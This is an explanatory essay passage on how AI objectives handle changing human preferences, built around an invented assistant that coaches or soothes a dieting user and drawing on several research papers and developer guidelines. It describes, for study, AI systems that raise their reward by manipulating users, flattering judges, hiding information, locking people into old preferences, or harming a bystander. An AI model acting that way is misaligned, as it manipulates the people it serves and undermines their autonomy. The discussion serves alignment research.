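Alice's request in the example from Carroll and colleagues is different, because she told her assistant to refuse her unhealthy food even if she later asked for it. She meant the instruction to apply after a change of mind, or something that looked like one. But the general also meant his first order to apply even if he changed his mind, and his troops should still obey the second. Alice can likewise revoke her instruction if she has reconsidered and is thinking clearly. The assistant has the most reason to follow her original instruction when her new request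 comes from the kind of temporary state she wanted protection from.

The assistant will often be unable to tell a passing temptation from a real change of mind. When Alice gave the instruction, it could have asked how she would want to cancel it and whether it should hold only at certain times, such as late at night or after a bad day. It could also wait, if Alice has agreed that a midnight request for a burger takes effect in the morning. A passing temptation will probably be gone by then, while a real change of mind will not. The delay deprives her of one burger at most, but it would be much harder to justify if she wanted to cancel a refusal of medical treatment.

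A written instruction also needs a review date, because the person who wrote it may forget it or learn something new. If Alice confirms it after a year, the assistant is following a wish she still has. If she has dropped it, the assistant would need another reason to keep refusing, such as clear evidence that she can no longer decide for herself.

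## What should a system aim at if it can change people's preferences?

Alice asked her assistant to refuse her requests for fast food, and now she tries to order a burger. Reviewing her instruction once a year, or making her wait until morning for the burger, may help Alice. But a developer who trains an assistant for many users must choose an objective before any of their preferences change, and that objective determines how much weight a user's earlier and later preferences get.

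In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives. Two of them are real-time reward, under which a system can score higher by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and one-step reward, under which it can score higher by showing clickbait. An invented example shows how the other six differ.

For ten evenings, Alice's assistant follows one of three plans. It can coach her by suggesting healthy dinners and refusing to order fast food. It can place whatever order she makes, without comment. Or it can soothe her by telling her not to worry about her health and suggesting burgers. Carroll and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to soothe Alice because this leaves her more satisfied than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice starts out strict about food, and coaching keeps her strict throughout. If the assistant only places orders, she relaxes after the fourth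 evening, and if it soothes her, she relaxes after the first.

| Score for one evening | Coach | Place orders | Soothe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Alice | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Relaxed Alice | 1 | 6 | 10 |

Placing orders counts as inaction here. The six objectives then give these totals:

| Objective | Who scores the ten evenings | Coach | Place orders | Soothe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | Alice as she is after the last evening | 80 | 60 | 100 |
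| Initial reward | Alice as she was at the start | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Reward under natural change | For each evening, Alice as she would have been by then under inaction | 38 | 56 | 60 |
| Real-time reward with influence forbidden | Alice as she is each evening, but only for plans under which she changes exactly as she would under inaction | Not allowed | 56 | Not allowed |
| Privileged reward | One version of Alice that the developer picks, here the strict one | 80 | 50 | 0 |
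| ParetoUD | Every version of Alice, each of whom must score the plan at least as high as inaction | Not allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |

### Scoring by the last preferences or the first

Final reward is appealing because people often understand what they wanted only afterwards, but the system can change the preferences it is judged by. Soothing scores highest in the table because it produces an Alice who is glad that the assistant soothed her. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist took three steps to become worthwhile under real-time reward, but it is worthwhile immediately under final reward because only the converted Bob's scores count.

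Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it. A model trained this way can get better ratings by flattering its judges, sounding authoritative or hiding information from them.

Under initial reward, nothing the system does to Alice's later preferences can change the score, which seems to solve this problem. But initial reward can lead to lock-in, in which the system holds people to preferences they had earlier. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers measure his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers and objects, the highest-scoring policy is to turn him back into one. Measuring his preferences again every month might not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he would ask for more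 conspiracy theories.

A system can also lock people into their current preferences by keeping them from new experiences. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who at first enjoys only delivering finished soups. Players come to like whatever they do, so putting one onion in a pot would shift half of the player's enjoyment to that task. A robot aiming to satisfy the player's initial preferences would have reason to block the player's way to the onions, even when using them would raise the team's score.

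Serving someone's initial preferences can require changing them. In another of their examples, which they admit is rather implausible, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks only one. An assistant can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, and he then drinks two. His day improves from −1 to 0 by his initial preferences, but it is worth −5 by his new ones, because he is anxious and still falls short of his aim. The would-be poet is a similar case, since an assistant that fulfilled his ambition would leave him disliking his life.

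### Scoring by the preferences people would have had

Reward under natural change judges outcomes by the preferences a person would have developed without the system, so it does not hold people to the preferences they had at a single moment. However, it leaves out any improvement that the system itself might make possible. It can also lead a system to serve preferences that nobody has. If Alice's assistant could switch plans, it would get the highest total, 92, by coaching her for four evenings and then soothing her for six. But coaching would have kept her strict, so on the fifth evening it would offer her burgers she does not want, because she would have wanted them by then if it had left her alone.

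The same problem occurs with clickbait. A reader who had seen only ordinary news would have stayed trusting, so this objective scores clickbait at a trusting reader's 8 points for every step. That totals 80 over ten steps, but the real reader becomes disillusioned and provides only 17.

A developer can instead forbid the system from influencing preferences and maximise real-time reward within that limit. This rules out manipulation by definition, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it also leaves inaction as the only optimal policy. A language tutor whose pupil grew to love Spanish would break the rule, as would an assistant that talked Alice out of her diet.

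### Picking one version of a person, or asking them all

If a developer knows which version of a person judges best, they can use privileged reward, which evaluates every outcome by that version's preferences. One candidate is the person as she would be if she knew more and thought faster, though nobody can put a real person in that condition and ask her. Carroll and colleagues take this idea from a 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

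Choosing among the versions that do exist takes a moral judgment that can't be derived from the scores. Bob and Diana, the tired woman whose AI trainer nudges her to exercise, have identical scores. Yet many people would side with the original Bob, who wants no conspiracy theories, and with the energised Diana, who wants the nudges. A rule based only on the scores must treat the two cases alike, so if those people are right, it will be wrong about one of them. Even a well-chosen version can cause trouble, as it does for the man who wanted to drink two units of water.

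ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. Its first condition is that the policy be unambiguously desirable:

expected total by θ under the policy ≥ expected total by θ under inaction, for every reachable θ.

A condition θ is reachable if at least one policy could bring it about. The second requirement, Pareto efficiency, rules out a policy if another policy that meets the first requirement is at least as good by every θ and better by at least one. The rule is attractive because it permits influence that every version of a person would welcome, while guaranteeing that no version expects to be worse off than if the system had done nothing.

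Inaction always meets the first condition, since it is as good as itself. Other policies often fail because one version of the person objects. Strict Alice would score ten evenings of coaching at 80 and inaction at 50, but relaxed Alice would score coaching at 10 and inaction at 60, so coaching fails. Soothing fails too, because strict Alice scores it at 0, even though relaxed Alice scores it at 100. An objection of any size is enough, so coaching would still fail if relaxed Alice scored it just one point below inaction, however much it helped strict Alice.

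The rule also counts versions of a person that the system could create but never does. An assistant that could persuade Alice to hate vegetables would need the approval of a version of Alice who hates vegetables. The more ways a system can change people, the less this rule tends to let it do.

ParetoUD selects inaction in four of Carroll and colleagues' five worked examples. In the fifth, it allows the assistant to frighten the thirsty man into drinking more, a result they consider hard to assess. They suggest that when no action satisfies the rule, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably select inaction in most real situations too, and that this kind of robustness can't replace a view about which preference changes are good.

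### Choosing a baseline

Reward under natural change, the ban on influence and ParetoUD all use inaction as their baseline. Coaching counts as influence against that baseline because it keeps Alice strict when she would otherwise have relaxed.

How much influence a plan has depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose the developer counts the evenings on which Alice's condition differs from what it would have been if the system had done nothing. Coaching changes six evenings, and soothing changes only three because she was going to relax soon anyway. If the baseline is instead a human dietitian who would have kept her strict, coaching changes none, placing orders changes six and soothing changes nine. A limit of four evenings would therefore allow soothing and forbid coaching under the first baseline, and do the reverse under the second.

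Inaction is a strange baseline for teachers and therapists, because people go to them to change. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They also concede that inaction is a poor baseline when a person's current path involves addiction, violence or discrimination, because it may do more harm than intervening.

Like a news feed, an assistant has no obvious inactive setting. An assistant that places every order without comment makes fast food easier to get than if Alice had to walk to a restaurant, and one that asks "are you sure?" makes it harder. Choosing the dietitian as the baseline assumes that Alice ought to have someone encouraging her to eat well. That assumption may be reasonable, but it is a judgment about what is good for her, which the calculation cannot justify.

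### Judging how the change came about

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy depends on how the values change, so a developer can assess it without judging whether the new values are better than the old ones.

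Ammann gives the example of two people who come to love jazz. One is curious about what his friend hears in it and goes to concerts until he hears it too. The other joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love jazz. She proposes judging each change by how far the person directed it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Someone whose video feed gradually fills with jazz falls between the two.

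By this test, whether Alice's burger is fine depends on how she came to want it. If she relaxed after good blood tests and a talk with her doctor, an assistant that kept refusing her would be obstructing a legitimate change. If she relaxed because the assistant spent weeks soothing her, it should not treat her new wish as permission to continue. Many cases will be harder to judge. For example, she may have grown tired of cooking during a busy month, without being manipulated but also without ever deciding anything. Ammann offers the criterion as a starting point, and it does not settle how much self-direction is enough.

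Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a model of preferences alone could not apply such a test, because a ranking doesn't record why Alice now prefers burgers to salad. They want models that also represent the reasons behind a value. One value may then improve on another by correcting an error or omission in it, or by explaining when each of two conflicting values should take priority.

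Alice might say that her old rule ignored dinners with friends, and that she now wants to protect her health without dreading every meal. This gives the assistant more reason to accept the change than if she could only say that burgers smell good. But people can invent good reasons for what they already want, and a chatbot can supply them. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that after a long conversation it becomes hard to tell a user's own preferences from those the model suggested and she accepted.

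### Setting limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence preferences and try to set limits on it. In their proposal, Constructive Alignment, a system maximises its best estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits the total conflict between layers of preference, such as a craving and a long-term commitment.
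- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person, as she is at the end, would regret what happened.
- Bounded influence limits how far her preferences may move from a baseline, both in total and in a single step.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences do not grow, on average.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

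Some of these do little to protect Alice on their own. Her craving for burgers conflicts with her commitment to her health. Soothing her could pass the coherence test because it removes this conflict by weakening the commitment. It could also pass the endorsement test because a soothed Alice may regret nothing, which is the same weakness that final reward has. Bounded influence might prevent the soothing, depending on the baseline.

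Epistemic integrity is the more useful constraint here. If Alice's health problems are real, telling her not to worry makes her beliefs less accurate, so the constraint forbids it whatever she later thinks of the burgers. But it would not stop an assistant from changing the subject whenever she mentioned her health, as long as the assistant said nothing false. The empowerment constraint favours asking her what has changed before refusing her for good or helping her forget the diet.

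Kanwal and Tran do not specify the limits, the baseline, or how to measure conflict or regret, and they report no experiments. They say their five constraints are one possible set. Their proposal makes a developer's choices visible, but two developers could both follow it and treat Alice in opposite ways.

### Asking people which changes they would endorse

A developer could also leave more of this to Alice. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, like an addict's wish not to want the drug. Kanwal and Tran also use the word for their five constraints, although those come from the designer, not from a survey of users. Carroll and colleagues note that their own framework can express meta-preferences only indirectly, because each version of a person scores actions and their results. They suggest letting each version also score changes from one set of preferences to another.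 Strict Alice could then give a low score to becoming relaxed through soothing and a high score to becoming relaxed after good news from her doctor.

Alice's original instruction was partly a meta-preference of this kind. When she gave it, the assistant could also have asked which reasons for dropping the diet she would accept. Her answer would often help it respond to her burger order. But meta-preferences change too. Relaxed Alice may be glad she relaxed, and may think her earlier conditions came from a bad fright. Asking which attitude to change she would endorse raises the same problem, because her answer to that could also change.

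Edelman and colleagues add that such corrections always rely on outside standards. Somebody has to decide how much Alice must know before her endorsement counts, and whether to discount what she says when she is hungry. This is a reason not to treat her answers as final, but a weaker reason not to ask for them, because they are still better evidence of what she would accept than a guess based on her orders.

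On many services, people can express a meta-preference only through their behaviour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose considered judgment decides whether she opens something and whose impulses decide how long she stays. Suppose tempting videos hold her for 20 minutes and videos she values more hold her for 10. A system that maximises viewing time will keep offering the tempting ones unless she opens them less than half the time. She gives up some enjoyment now by refusing them, in return for better suggestions later, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Users who do not look that far ahead end up serving the system's objective.

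Shirali proves that even a signal that takes slightly more effort, such as an extra click to show disapproval, can greatly reduce how far ahead a user must plan. Alice's app could have a button that means "don't suggest this, even if I order it". But Shirali assumes that a user's considered interests stay fixed during a session. The button would help Alice resist a craving, but it would not show the assistant whether she has changed her mind about the diet.

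### Giving the system no credit for changing people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid deciding which preferences are good. They call part of a system's surroundings delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, and they suggest that people's preferences are often like this. Their method works out how much reward an action would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action:

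value of an action = expected reward from that action, with preferences as they would be under the default.

An action can still earn reward by serving people well, but it earns nothing by way of changing what they want.

In Farquhar and colleagues' example, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It gets 1 point for taking a long path and 10 for taking a short one, but a person is standing in the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10 points. Their agent treats the person's position as delicate and takes the long path, because it scores its actions as if he were still standing there. If he falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. It responds to changes in the delicate part of its surroundings but has no incentive to cause them.

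The method also needs a default, and Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to get one. A developer can simulate what would happen under a trusted policy, use a rule for how preferences usually change, or hold preferences fixed at their present value. Experiments alone cannot in general measure effects of this kind over more than one step, so the developer must rely on a simulation or on further assumptions.

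Farquhar and colleagues tried all three on the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues' study. Averaged over 100 runs, users' interests still drifted, but more slowly than under ordinary training and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed users' interests somewhat on that site, and accurate ones, which repeat the same topics, changed them faster.

Removing a system's incentive to change preferences is therefore enough only if those preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They think political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many directions. But they also describe a case where the content a user finds most interesting happens to be what would radicalise her, so her beliefs are not stable. Stability is hard to prove, even though a single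 bad outcome is enough to rule it out.

Suppose Alice's assistant scores its plans as if her present preferences will last. While she is strict, it coaches her, which scores 8 points an evening, and soothing her would not score higher. This is an improvement over final reward. But if her preferences relax during a holiday, it starts soothing her, which then scores 10 points an evening. Coaching keeps her strict and soothing keeps her relaxed, so the assistant reinforces whichever preferences she already has, even though it has no incentive to do so.

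### What developers tell their models

Companies have to instruct their models while these questions are open. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. According to the constitution, Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. Reliance on Claude is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming and may be happy to rely on Claude for it, but she might not endorse that reliance if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. The constitution also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Like Ammann's criterion, this tests the process of influence.

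OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. Under the February 2025 version, the assistant should not agree to everything and may push back politely when a request goes against the user's best interests. An October 2025 revision discouraged replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company has changed the document substantially since the first version in 2024, partly as it learned more about what users prefer.

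An assistant that followed either document would probably remind Alice of her earlier request, ask whether she has changed her mind, and order the burger if she says she has. That seems a sensible way to treat a competent adult, and it does not require any of the six objectives. The right response is less clear on the fortieth evening, if Alice has said yes every time and her health is getting worse. Her long-term interests then conflict with her right to decide, and "on reflection" does not specify whether the strict or the relaxed Alice should do the reflecting.

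Edelman and colleagues criticise written principles for leaving this kind of gap. A model told to be helpful could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without the answers, and the word "helpful" doesn't determine which it should do. Explaining the reasons behind a principle, as the constitution does at length, should leave fewer ways to interpret it. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes, so finding out how a model treats someone like Alice would require testing it over many evenings.
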